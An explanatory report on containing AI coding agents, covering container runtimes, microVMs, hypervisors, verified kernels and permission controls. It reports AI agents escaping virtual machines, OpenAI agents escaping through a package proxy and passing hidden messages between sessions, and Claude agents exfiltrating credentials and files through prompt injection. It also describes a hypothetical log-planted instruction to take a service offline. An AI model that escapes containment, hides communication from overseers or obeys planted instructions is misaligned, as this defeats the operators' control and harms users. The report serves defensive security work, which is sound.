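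RuntimeClass settles how a pod is isolated, but Kubernetes' usual objects suit agents poorly in other respects. They work best for many identical copies of a program, any of which can replace another, whereas an agent needs one long-lived workspace of its own. Operators can assemble that from existing parts for each agent, but the developers consider this unmanageable at scale. Google therefore introduced Agent Sandbox at the KubeCon conference in November 2025, as Kaiser (2025) reports in *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*. It adds four kinds of object to Kubernetes:

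- A Sandbox is a single pod with a fixed network name and storage that survives restarts. Its controller can pause it, resume it or delete it on schedule.
- A SandboxTemplate is a reusable definition, so a platform team can settle the image, the runtime and the limits once.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of sandboxes from a template running before anyone needs them.
- A SandboxClaim is a request for one of those ready sandboxes.

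In the billing example, the platform team would write a template that names gVisor as the runtime, so the developer never has to think about kernels. The team would also keep a few sandboxes warm. When the developer hands over the repair, the agent software files a claim and receives a running sandbox without waiting the second or so that a new pod takes to start.

Agent Sandbox still relies on the runtime for isolation. The shortest example in the Kubernetes project's documentation, *Agent Sandbox*, specifies only a name and a container image, with no RuntimeClass. On a typical cluster, copying that example creates a Sandbox object that runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel.

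Podala Narasimha publishes a fuller definition that specifies gVisor, withholds the service-account token and applies most of the container hardening described earlier. A separate policy controls the network. He also wants a fresh sandbox for every session, because anything a hijacked agent leaves behind could affect the sandbox's next user. Agent Sandbox's persistent storage makes it easy to reuse a sandbox across sessions, so operators have to decide when the work is over and delete the sandbox.

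The software has matured quickly. In March 2026 the Kubernetes project still described it as in development. By late November its installation instructions used version 1.0.2 as their example, and the format for defining a Sandbox had moved from alpha to beta, which means that the developers consider it fit for wider use but may still change its details. A version number above 1 therefore does not guarantee that today's definitions will work unchanged next year, or measure the strength of the underlying runtime.

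### Why Docker gives each agent a private engine

Agent Sandbox is meant for clusters, but many coding agents run on a developer's laptop and have to build and start containers themselves. For example, the billing system's tests might need a database container. The two usual ways for an agent inside a container to start another container are both dangerous.

The developer can give the agent access to the control socket of the host's Docker engine, the same kind of access that OpenAI's o1 model used. Or she can run a second Docker engine inside the agent's container (Docker-in-Docker). That engine has to set up namespaces and attach file systems, so it normally requires a privileged container, and Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) acknowledges that these privileges undermine the isolation.

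Docker Sandboxes, the company's product for agents, puts each agent in a microVM with its own kernel and its own Docker engine. The engine can have every privilege it needs, because those privileges apply only inside the microVM. When the agent builds an image or starts the database, it uses this private engine, to which the containers on the developer's machine are not visible. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, which uses the virtualization features built into each operating system, because many developers work on Macs or Windows machines and Firecracker runs only on Linux. Docker warns readers not to assume that Firecracker's published speed and memory figures apply to Docker's monitor.

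gVisor offers another answer to the same problem. Perot and Chen run a complete Docker engine inside gVisor and let an agent use it to execute code. They have to switch on raw network access for the engine to work, but the container needs no real privileges on the host.

Docker's technical documentation, *Architecture*, describes several deliberate paths from its sandboxes back to the host, although Docker claims there is "no path back to the host". If the developer shares her project folder directly, the agent edits the real files on her disk and can still plant the kind of Git hook described earlier. A second kernel doesn't protect her from a script that she later runs herself. Docker's clone mode does help, because the agent works on a private copy and can only read the original repository.

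Tools can also run outside the microVM. Agents often reach other software through small connector programs called MCP servers, and those that the developer installs locally run on the host. A gateway passes the agent's requests to them and can apply a policy first. Some supported agents also share a store of reusable task instructions, called "skills", and each sandbox can write to it unless the developer opts out. A hijacked agent could presumably leave instructions there for agents in other sandboxes without attacking any kernel.

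### Does gVisor count as a separate kernel?

Both gVisor and virtual machines depend on the host's kernel. Critics of gVisor object that its Sentry is a program running on that kernel, but virtual machine monitors are also ordinary host programs, and KVM is part of the kernel itself. Both designs reduce the access that the code inside them has to the host's kernel.

The objection does identify a real difference. An attacker who takes over the Sentry can immediately make a short list of permitted system calls to the host's kernel, whereas one who takes over a guest's kernel must first capture the monitor or a helper, or find a flaw in KVM. The processor enforces this separation between guest and host. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy accordingly scores virtual machines higher.

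Special features can also make gVisor expose more of the host's kernel. For example, programs that use a graphics processor need to communicate with its driver, which is in the host's kernel, and Adam the Automator notes that gVisor's method of passing these requests through exposes some of the kernel's code. Enabling this feature for an agent that only edits text adds risk without any benefit.

gVisor therefore meets the main complaint about containers, which is that unreviewed code has direct access to the whole of a shared kernel. It does not satisfy people such as Superuser's panellists, who want a boundary that the processor enforces. An operator who can't easily run virtual machines, for instance because the cluster's nodes are themselves virtual machines without support for nesting, still gains a great deal from gVisor in its default mode, which does not need the processor's virtualization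 features.

### What a second kernel leaves exposed

The more damaging objection is that a separate kernel does not restrict what the agent is already allowed to do, such as sending data over a permitted connection. In a demonstration, Perot and Chen asked an agent inside gVisor to take a screenshot of a website. The agent's chat interface could not display the picture, so the agent, on its own initiative, uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with a link. The picture showed gVisor's public home page, so the upload did no harm. If it had shown a page of customer invoices, the same upload would have published them, and gVisor, working as designed, would not have stopped it. Elsewhere in the demonstration, a GitHub token goes into a configuration file that another agent can read.

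For this reason, some organizations that recommend separate kernels rank them below other controls. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists limits on network connections and file writes as mandatory for agents, but a separate kernel only as recommended.

The NCSC's advice gives the network its own scale. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes four levels:

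1. The agent has unrestricted access to the internet.
2. It can contact only addresses on an approved list.
3. It can contact only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The billing agent needs a package index and a repository, so it could not work above the second level unless somebody downloaded the packages beforehand and delivered its repair. Heaton notes that even an agent with read-only access can leak data, because a web address it visits can carry private information. The NCSC also counts every key, login session and access grant the agent holds as part of the damage it could do. It recommends a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials with only the permissions the task requires, and a way to halt the agent at once. An operator can do all of this for an agent in a plain container, and using a microVM does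 not ensure that any of it is done.

People who want separate kernels generally agree and add such controls themselves. Docker, for example, uses a proxy on the host much like the one in Anthropic's sample configuration.

They also reply, reasonably, that these controls need protecting too. The proxy that holds the key usually runs on the same host as the agent. If the agent is in a plain container, a single kernel flaw can let an attacker take over the proxy, steal the key and change the list of approved addresses. With a separate kernel for the agent, the same flaw would normally give the attacker control of only the guest, and the proxy would keep blocking requests to unapproved addresses.

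## The view that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough

A virtual machine's separate kernel keeps an agent's system calls away from the host, but the host still has to run code that responds to the guest. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits argues in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a skilled agent can break through that code. He published the piece in August 2026, after an OpenAI model had escaped three times from a virtual machine on his computer.

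Dinaburg argues that an agent that downloads, builds and debugs software needs a network connection, and that its user wants to see its screen and move files in and out. The host therefore runs code that processes data from the guest to draw the display, transfer files and forward traffic. He says that for a long time he would have expected an agent to fail at exploiting this code. A cyber-capable agent can now read the source code, build small copies of it to experiment on, abandon an approach that fails and carry on for hours.

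In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) introduced Dinaburg's conclusion with the words "It won't work." Schneier is a well-known writer on security, but he added no evidence. Dinaburg's claim is also narrower than his title. He says an "off-the-shelf" virtual machine exposes too much code, and he recommends leaner virtual machines.

### Planning for an attacker who doesn't give up

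Dinaburg advises operators to treat a cyber-capable agent as an "advanced persistent threat". Security engineers use this term for skilled groups, often working for governments, that choose a target and keep trying until they get in. Most criminals look for an easy victim and move on if a system is hard to break into, so a reasonably well-kept system can avoid them. Defenders facing a persistent group have to assume that some barrier will eventually fail, and plan to detect the failure and limit the damage.

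For a virtual machine, this means removing every feature the task doesn't need. Even a display adds code that an attacker can exploit, so an agent that works only through text commands should not have one. Dinaburg also wants operators to restrict the agent's network access and credentials, watch what it does, limit how long it runs and give it a clean environment each time. Together, the last two measures mean that an agent that has spent an hour studying the host loses whatever it stored in the guest.

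Dinaburg now also considers rapid updates a requirement, and has given up his preference for older, stable versions of Linux. The companies and volunteers who maintain those versions copy repairs from the newest code into the old, which takes time, and they may skip a repair that nobody has labelled as a security fix. For example, Linux developers merged a one-line repair for a flaw called Januscape on 19 June 2026 and released fixed stable kernels on 4 July (The Hacker News, 2026). Two days later, Debian had repaired its newest release, but not the older one that Dinaburg uses. Anyone able to work out the flaw from its repair had more than two weeks to do so before most users could install the fix.

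### What lies beneath the guest

A conventional virtual machine relies on several layers of code and hardware, and an attacker may need a flaw in only one or two of them. The table shows which layers a Firecracker microVM removes.

| Layer | What it does for the guest | In a Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated devices | Imitate disks, network cards, displays, USB controllers and older hardware | A few simple ones remain |
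| Virtual machine monitor | Creates the virtual machine and passes data between guest and host | Remains, but is much smaller |
| Networking library | Turns the guest's traffic into ordinary connections from the host | Gone; the host's kernel carries the traffic |
| Firmware | Starts the simulated computer and keeps some memory off limits to the guest's kernel | Gone; Firecracker loads the guest's kernel directly |
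| KVM | Controls the guest's memory and its use of the processor | Remains |
| Rest of the host's kernel | Stores the guest's disk file and moves its network traffic | Remains, behind a system-call filter |
| Processor | Separates the guest's memory from the host's | Remains |

QEMU can connect a guest to the network through libslirp, an easily overlooked library that needs no special setup on the host. Dinaburg didn't know what libslirp was, or that his copy had known flaws, until the agent found them.

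A microVM removes most of the code in the upper layers. According to Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, QEMU has about two million lines of code and Firecracker about 50,000. The lower layers remain, because both designs depend on KVM.

Januscape was a flaw in KVM. To run a guest, KVM keeps private tables that mirror the guest's memory layout, and it reuses old tables where it can. For about 16 years, it sometimes reused a table of the wrong type, which corrupted the kernel's records. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, published a demonstration in which a guest crashes the host, stopping every other virtual machine on it. He says a second, unpublished version lets the guest run code on the host as root. The attack doesn't involve the virtual machine monitor, so replacing QEMU with a smaller one doesn't fix the flaw.

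An attacker needs root inside the guest, and the host must allow nested virtualization, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. Operators can block the attack by turning that feature off, but a company that wants to run a microVM for each agent inside a rented cloud virtual machine usually needs the feature, so its cloud provider has to leave it on. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, says the flaw affected every Ubuntu release, but only on Intel and AMD processors. In June, Kim had published a separate escape for Arm servers through KVM's virtual interrupt controller, which tells a guest when a device needs attention.

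Some flaws are in the processor itself. Modern processors predict which instructions a program will run next and start on them early, which can leave traces that reveal secrets in memory. According to a summary of ETH Zurich research posted to the Openwall security mailing list (2025), the predictor in every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5 could not distinguish the host from a guest, a flaw called VMScape. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page also lists several Intel generations, and warns that a guest may be able to influence predictions made while a monitor such as QEMU is running. The flaw threatens the secrecy of memory but does not by itself give the guest control of the host. Using a microVM does not remove the flaw, because its monitor runs on the same processor.

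### A smaller monitor

Dinaburg first suggests using Firecracker. The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, though the model did freeze the host through flaws in the Linux kernel. Using Firecracker removes most emulated devices, the networking library and the firmware, but the operator still has to trust Firecracker's own code, KVM, the rest of the host's kernel and the processor.

Firecracker's code has flaws too. In April 2026, Anthropic reported one in the part that connects virtual devices to the guest. An attacker with root access in the guest could crash the monitor and perhaps run code on the host. Edera says that Amazon Web Services (AWS) patched it quickly and that no AWS service was affected. Writing Firecracker in Rust did not prevent the flaw, because code that handles memory shared with a guest has to bypass some of the language's checks. Firecracker's jailer, if the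 operator used it, would still have confined an attacker who took over the monitor.

Edera notes that Kata Containers often uses QEMU by default. QEMU sometimes runs as root, and when it does, an attacker who takes it over has full access to the host.

### No monitor for each guest

Edera argues that designers should remove the monitor altogether, even if it is small. It says small programs used to be safe because human reviewers could eventually examine all of their code, and few people had the time to search for a flaw the reviewers had missed. If an AI model can search 50,000 lines in hours, attackers can find the remaining flaws sooner than maintainers can fix them.

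The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it sells an alternative. Its product uses Xen, a hypervisor, which is the privileged software that creates virtual machines and isolates them from each other. On a KVM host, the Linux kernel does this job in addition to its usual work. Xen runs directly on the hardware, beneath every operating system, and a privileged Linux virtual machine running on Xen manages the others.

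When a guest in Edera's system needs something from the host, it writes a message in a fixed format to a page of memory shared with the privileged Linux system, instead of operating an emulated disk or network card. Xen then notifies a program there, written in Rust, that serves all the guests. The program checks which guest sent the message, does the work and writes a reply. The host no longer has to interpret the long sequences of device commands in which the Firecracker flaw and many QEMU flaws arose.

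The design removes a source of flaws, but the operator still has to trust Xen and the processor, as well as the privileged Linux system and the program that handles the messages. Xen is written in C, and its maintainers regularly publish security advisories. Xen Project's *Xen Security Advisory 480 v3 (CVE-2026-23554)* describes a flaw in how Xen manages guests' memory on Intel processors. The flaw could give a guest greater privileges or crash the whole host, and the patch was the only defence. Another Xen Project advisory concerns grant tables, which guests use to share memory and which Edera's messages depend on. Both flaws affected only certain types of guest, so whether Edera's customers were exposed would depend on how Edera runs their guests.

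Edera acknowledges Xen's history of flaws and says its own product has less production experience than Firecracker or Kata. It also grades the competing designs from A to F and gives the only A to itself. A 2025 audit by Trail of Bits, which Edera says found no serious flaws in the boundary between guest and host, is better evidence. But Edera's argument about AI also applies to its own product, because a model that can search all of Firecracker can also search the message-handling program, and may make good progress on Xen. In Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, the company says it rewrote QEMU's file-sharing component in Rust for its own use, so some of its code on the host still has to process complicated requests from guests.

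Edera also plans a KVM version for customers who can't use Xen. It will need a monitor, and the company says it won't offer the same protection.

### A kernel with a mathematical proof

Searching for flaws faster doesn't help an attacker if a program has none. seL4 is a very small kernel that provides little more than memory protection, scheduling and communication between programs. Its developers have proved mathematically that its C code does what its specification requires, for every possible input. For some versions, they have also proved that a program cannot change data without permission (integrity) or read it without permission (confidentiality).

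Agents need Linux, so an operator would run Linux as a guest on seL4. Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems' *x86-64 VMM for seL4* proposes this arrangement for Intel and AMD machines. It would have about 10,000 lines of trusted kernel code, compared with hundreds of thousands in Xen or KVM systems. Each guest would have its own monitor, which would run as an ordinary program and have access only to that guest. If the billing agent took over its monitor, seL4 would still prevent the monitor from reaching the other guests.

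seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the proof's limits. The developers assume that the hardware works as described, that about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory behave correctly. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, so it would not rule out a flaw like VMScape.

The larger difficulty is that the proofs don't cover the version an operator would need on a common server. seL4's *Verified Configurations* gives the current position:

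- **Intel and AMD, 64-bit:** The developers have proved that the code matches its specification, but only without hypervisor mode, which seL4 needs to run Linux as a guest. They have not completed the integrity and confidentiality proofs.
- **Arm, 64-bit:** The proof that the code matches its specification includes hypervisor mode. The integrity proof is still in progress.
- **All processors:** No proof covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can write to.

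The Intel proof has excluded hypervisor mode since the developers announced it in 2018. The Arm systems listed in seL4's *Supported platforms* are mostly small boards for development or embedded use, such as the Raspberry Pi. Servers commonly have dozens of processor cores, and seL4 can use several at once, but its developers describe verifying the multicore version as an unfunded background activity.

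AWS has brought verification to ordinary cloud servers by a different route. In June 2026 it made its Nitro Isolation Engine available on all machines with its Arm-based Graviton5 processor. The engine is a small Rust component of AWS's hypervisor, and the rest of the hypervisor must go through it to reach a customer's memory. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS has proved the engine prevents one customer from reading or changing another's data during the operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, report that it is about 330,000 lines long.

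AWS hasn't yet verified how the engine manages certain devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Kim's Arm escape exploited KVM's version of that controller, so the gap matters, although the AWS code is different. AWS also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. It plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs, but its claims haven't been independently checked yet.

AWS says more than half of the processor capacity it adds is Graviton (InfoQ, 2026), but that includes older generations, which don't have the verified engine. The engine also separates only whole rented machines from one another. If a company runs ten agents in containers on one Graviton5 machine, an ordinary Linux kernel still separates them, so each agent would need its own rented machine to benefit.

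### A separate computer

Verification still requires trusting the hardware, so the most cautious operators give the agent its own physical computer, with no other work running and nothing of value stored on it. If the agent breaks out of its virtual machine, there is then nothing valuable on the host for it to reach. Dinaburg relied partly on this arrangement, accepting the risk of his experiment because his test computer held nothing particularly important.

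A separate computer removes the shared kernel, the shared hypervisor and any leak through a shared processor, but it doesn't remove the network. An agent that controls a spare laptop on the office network can attack the company's other machines. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, says his opening question is "Why is this computer connected to the Internet?" People also have to be careful with the files they carry back from the separate computer. Cleaning up is harder than deleting a virtual machine, because an agent with full control of a physical computer may be able to change the firmware, which survives reinstalling the operating system.

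A separate computer also does little to protect the billing agent's repository token, which is valuable wherever the computer is. Physical separation suits tasks such as analysing malware or testing a model's hacking skills, where the operator can supply everything beforehand and collect only the results.

*Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) describes a proposal called Guillotine that goes further still. Engineers would design the hypervisor together with the processor, memory, storage and network card, so that an AI could not learn how its containment works from the hardware's behaviour. They would also add physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants. The proposal is meant for AI systems that might threaten humanity's existence, and no company could buy such a machine for a coding agent today.

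### Why confidential computing does not solve the problem

Cloud providers also sell "confidential" virtual machines, in which the processor encrypts the guest's memory and stops the host from reading or changing it. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

Confidential computing protects the guest from the host, which is the opposite of what containing an agent requires. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the technology adds a misbehaving host to the list of possible attackers and aims to protect the guest's memory and kernel from it. Intel counts the software inside the guest among the parts that TDX has to trust, but when that software is an agent, the operator doesn't trust it. An agent in a confidential virtual machine can still attack the virtual machine monitor and KVM, and the encryption makes it harder for the operator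 to inspect the agent's memory for signs of misbehavior. The operator can still cut off the guest's processor time or shut it down.

Confidential computing could help protect other workloads on the agent's host. If a company runs its customer database in a confidential virtual machine, an agent that escapes onto the same host should not be able to read the database's memory. The agent could still stop the database from running, because confidential computing doesn't prevent a host from cutting off a virtual machine's resources.

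### Agents that are not trying to escape

Most agents have no reason to attack their virtual machine, and many couldn't if they tried. Dinaburg told his agent to escape, gave it hours to work and used a cybersecurity model that OpenAI had offered him in preview. The billing agent has a fault to repair, may use a much weaker model and could finish in twenty minutes. An ordinary virtual machine is probably strong enough for almost every such session.

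The operator doesn't fully control what the agent tries to do. An attacker could use prompt injection, such as a line in a customer's bug report, to instruct the agent to break out of its virtual machine. A capable model that followed the instruction would then be attempting much the same task as Dinaburg's agent, even if it had good intentions at the start of the session.

Prompt injection gives a model a goal but not the skill to achieve it, so a weak model would still fail on its own. An attacker can get around this by preparing the exploit elsewhere, with a stronger model and as much time as needed, and hiding it in a package that the billing agent would only have to install. A time limit on the session would help little, because a finished exploit may work in seconds. Patching quickly and using a smaller virtual machine monitor would help more. So would an unusual configuration, because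 the attacker has to prepare the exploit for a particular kernel and monitor without seeing the target.

An attacker also needs a reason to escape. Someone who has hijacked the billing agent can already use its repository token and may not want anything else. Escaping is worth the effort mainly when the host holds something the agent can't otherwise reach, such as another customer's virtual machine or the proxy that stores the company's keys.

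## The view that permissions matter more than the isolation layer

An agent in a flawless virtual machine can still delete a customer database if it holds the password. It can also reach the internet if it can get a permitted service to fetch web pages for it. Isolation limits what an agent can break into, but people who put permissions first expect most of the damage to come from what it can do without breaking into anything, which permissions limit. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, assumes in *Never give an AI agent a credential* that any sandbox will eventually fail, so it keeps credentials out of the sandbox altogether.

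Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that supports this view. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary setup steps, but it also asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's defences against hijacking had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment can stop such a theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's view.

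Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb from the developer Simon Willison, which Meta later formalized as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires a single session to have untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate externally or change things. The billing agent has all three because it reads customers' bug reports, holds a repository token and can contact a package index. Removing any one would greatly limit what a hijacker could do.

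### Reach as a graph

An allowlist shows only an agent's direct connections. To find its full reach, an operator can draw the company's systems as a graph, with an arrow from one system to another wherever the first can send requests to the second. A label on each arrow states what the receiving system permits. The operator then works outwards from the agent:

1. Mark the agent's sandbox as controlled by the agent.
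2. Follow every arrow that leaves a controlled system. The agent can contact the system at the other end, within the limits on the label.
3. Decide whether the agent could take over that system through a flaw. If so, mark it as controlled too, along with its connections and credentials.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no new systems turn up.

Suppose the billing agent may contact a package proxy and the source repository. The proxy is an internal server that downloads packages from public indexes and keeps copies for the company's programmers. In the repository, the agent may read the billing code and push changes to its own branch. The agent has no connection to the company's cloud account or the internet.

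The proxy has both. It can contact any internet address, because packages come from many places, and it stores copies of them in the cloud account under a role with access to all the company's storage. The table compares the allowlist as written with what the agent gains by taking over the proxy. The last column shows the same takeover after the operator has narrowed the proxy's access.

| System | Allowlist as written | Proxy taken over | Proxy taken over, with its access narrowed |
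|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Download packages | Full control | Full control |
| Source repository | Read the billing code, push to one branch | No change | No change |
| Cloud account | No access | Read and change all stored files | Read and change stored packages |
| Internet | No access | Any address | Listed package indexes |
| Machines that install packages from the proxy | No access | Plant code in their packages | Plant code, unless they check packages against a trusted signature |

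The last row is easy to miss because those machines contact the proxy, rather than the proxy contacting them. But they run whatever it sends them, so anyone who controls the proxy may be able to control them too.

The example is invented, but OpenAI's agents did escape in July through the one service on their allowlist, a package proxy, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026). One flaw let them make the proxy fetch any address they named, so they could get online without fully controlling it. GitLab advises operators to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact as if it faced the internet. The proxy should connect only to the package indexes it serves and refuse requests that a program downloading packages never makes, such as calls to its administration interface. Its normal traffic varies little, so an alert on long connections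 or large outgoing transfers should catch some of the abuse that gets past these limits.

The third step of the calculation is partly guesswork, because nobody knows which undiscovered flaws an agent might find. If an operator assumes that every system can be compromised, the agent's estimated reach soon covers most of the company. It is more useful to take each service on the allowlist in turn, assume that only it is compromised, and check what it exposes. In this example, the operator would find that the proxy's cloud role is far too broad, which is easy to fix.

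An agent can sometimes misuse an allowed service without taking it over. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher put a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the researcher's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now treats allowing an address as granting access to every function available there. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy that rejects any request carrying a key other than the session's own.

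### Which limits NVIDIA makes mandatory

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI Red Team. It makes three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- The agent may connect only to known, approved destinations.
- It may not write files outside its workspace.
- It may not write to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

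The network rule stops a hijacked agent from sending data out or giving an attacker a remote connection, unless the attacker has another exploit. The file rules protect scripts that will run later with the user's privileges, such as those that run whenever a command window opens. Configuration files have their own rule because they can contain commands that the agent's software runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wants users to make any changes to these files by hand, with no option to approve an exception for the agent.

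NVIDIA puts a separate kernel on its longer list of recommended controls, so its ranking supports the view that network limits come first. But secret injection, which keeps credentials away from the agent, is on the same list. The team based the ranking on its own experience with prompt injection, not on a measured comparison. A different order might make sense for an agent likely to attack the kernel. Rashidi found that studies almost never test isolation and access controls against each other on the same benchmark, so research can't settle the matter yet.

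Permissions also need enforcement that doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. Many teams give their agents a list of forbidden commands, but a program the agent starts can achieve the same result without using those commands. Rashidi describes an experiment in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub, and the researchers tested the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce file and network limits, because those limits then apply to every program in the sandbox, however it was started.

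On Kubernetes, a strict network policy starts by denying all traffic and then adds exceptions. Standard policies identify outside services by IP address, but those addresses change often, so Podala Narasimha recommends policies that use domain names. Azure and Google Cloud offer these in their managed Kubernetes services, while Amazon's customers have to install extra software or send traffic through a proxy. Podala Narasimha's sample policy still lets the agent look up any domain name. The agent can leak data by putting it in the name it looks up, because a cluster's name server normally forwards unfamiliar names to outside servers. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to trusted name servers, but those servers also need to refuse names that the agent has no reason to look up.

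### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds the real keys and decides when an agent may use them. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares three ways to build one. It is an individual draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

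| Arrangement | What the agent holds | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The broker adds the key to each request | No usable credential | Slower requests, and all of them fail if the broker does |
| The broker issues a short-lived token | A credential valid for seconds or minutes | A hijacker can use it until it expires, and some services don't offer such tokens |
| The broker hands over the real key and revokes it afterwards | The long-lived key | The key stays valid if revocation fails |

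Hartman prefers the short-lived token because the agent can then contact the service directly. GitHub, for example, can issue temporary tokens limited to particular repositories. The billing agent would receive one for the billing repository, and the long-lived key would stay with the broker. Hartman accepts the slower method for services that can't issue such tokens, and discourages giving the agent the real key.

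The open-source project agentgateway (2026) objects that even a short-lived token gives a reusable secret to a system that nobody trusts with secrets. It prefers the first method, in which the agent holds nothing worth stealing. The project makes a gateway that works this way, so it has an interest in recommending this method.

Docker uses this method in its sandboxes. The agent sees a placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy on the host inserts the real key only when an encrypted request leaves for a declared service. Anthropic separates the parts further in its hosted agent service. According to its article *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the program that calls the model runs apart from the sandbox that executes code, which keeps the sandbox away from the user's credentials.

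Agentgateway is right that an attacker can't steal a key the agent never had. But a hijacked agent can still ask the broker to send a harmful request, and the broker will attach a valid key. Hartman would also tie each token to a second secret held by the agent, so that a stolen token is useless elsewhere, but a hijacked agent has both. A credential's permissions therefore matter more than who holds it. A token that can push to only one branch limits the damage whether the broker or the agent holds it.

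To get a token under Hartman's scheme, the agent submits a form naming the service, the action, the exact resource and the time it needs. The form also includes a reason, which investigators can read later, but the broker must ignore it when deciding because a hijacked agent could write a convincing one. One part of the broker makes the decision and never touches a key, while another delivers credentials and acts only on signed decisions. This split limits the damage from a break-in but doesn't eliminate it. An attacker who takes over the deciding part can approve requests without seeing the stored keys, and one who takes over the delivering part gets live credentials.

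A broker is worth having only if the network blocks direct connections to the services it covers. Otherwise, an agent that finds a key somewhere else can go around it. Permissions also have to end with the work that needed them. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that withdraws each permission as soon as its subtask closes, so a token issued for downloading a library is no longer valid when the agent moves on to editing the billing code.

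### Approving what nobody can undo

Some permissions are too useful to withhold but too dangerous to grant in advance, so the usual approach is to ask a person each time. Hartman's broker approves routine requests automatically, sends riskier ones to the agent's owner, and requires the owner to pass a further identity check for destructive actions. If nobody answers within five minutes, the broker refuses the request by default.

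People are a weak safeguard when they have to approve many requests. Anthropic's records show that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and the company says users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes. Hartman suggests occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious to see whether the approver notices.

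A better remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work freely inside it. Isolation and permissions complement each other here, since an operator with a firm boundary can reserve human attention for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

Approvals also need to be narrow. NVIDIA says that approving an action once must not permit the agent to repeat it. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to the exact tool and arguments and makes it expire, so approval to restart the test server does not let the agent restart anything else.

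### No shared place to write

Two sessions with separate sandboxes are still connected if both can write to the same service and read what the other leaves there. That service adds a path in the graph between agents the operator meant to keep apart. OpenAI found that agents in its July test had used the package proxy both as a way out and to exchange messages, and it had to disable 311 package folders they had used for messaging.

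The habit had begun in training. OpenAI says agents left notes in shared systems, often to aid their own memory, and other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they were not alone. Agents can leave messages even when a service has no obvious place to write. OpenAI gives the example of an agent putting a message into the web addresses it requests, which then appear on an index page that other agents can read. An operator therefore has to check what a supposedly read-only service records and displays.

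A single agent can pass messages to its own later sessions in the same way. Anthropic warns that if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's stored memory, the agent will load them every time it starts. Podala Narasimha proposes keeping separate memory for each agent and customer, recording where every entry came from, and requiring a review before anything from an untrusted source is stored.

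### Kubernetes as a way to limit authority

The Kubernetes developers consider role-based access control, quotas and network policies essential for sharing a cluster safely. These controls matter most when an agent's job is to run the cluster, diagnosing and repairing faults. Such an agent needs authority over live systems, and a sandbox strict enough to remove that authority would also stop the agent from doing its job.

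Podala Narasimha's reference architecture, published in October 2026, is for such agents. He assumes that an attacker has complete control of the agent and asks which protections would still work. Each agent has its own service account, whose role is limited to particular namespaces and is usually read-only. The role does not allow the agent to read secrets, run commands inside other pods, create new tokens or edit roles, because an attacker could use any of these abilities to quickly gain more access.

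Roles can't express some of the limits an agent needs. A role can let an agent change how many copies of a program run, but it can't exclude zero, which would take the service offline. Kubernetes handles this with an admission rule, a check that the control plane applies to the content of a request before accepting it. The sample rule in the architecture blocks deleting a workload, scaling one to zero, and changing anything in the namespaces that belong to the control plane or the agents.

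The agent is meant to send every request to a gateway and never contact the control plane itself. The gateway checks the tool and its arguments, then passes permitted requests to a tool server that holds the necessary credentials. The preferred way to make most changes is a pull request, a proposed edit to the configuration files in a repository. A person reviews and merges it, and a separate program then applies the new configuration to the cluster. The team gets a record of the change and an easy way to reverse it.

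Suppose an attacker controls one program in the cluster and uses it to log an instruction for any agent reading the log to scale the checkout service to zero. An agent with read-only tools summarizes the log for a second agent, which plans the repairs without seeing the original text. If the second agent follows the instruction anyway, the gateway blocks any request to scale a service to zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, the admission rule blocks the request, and the series of blocked requests triggers an alarm.

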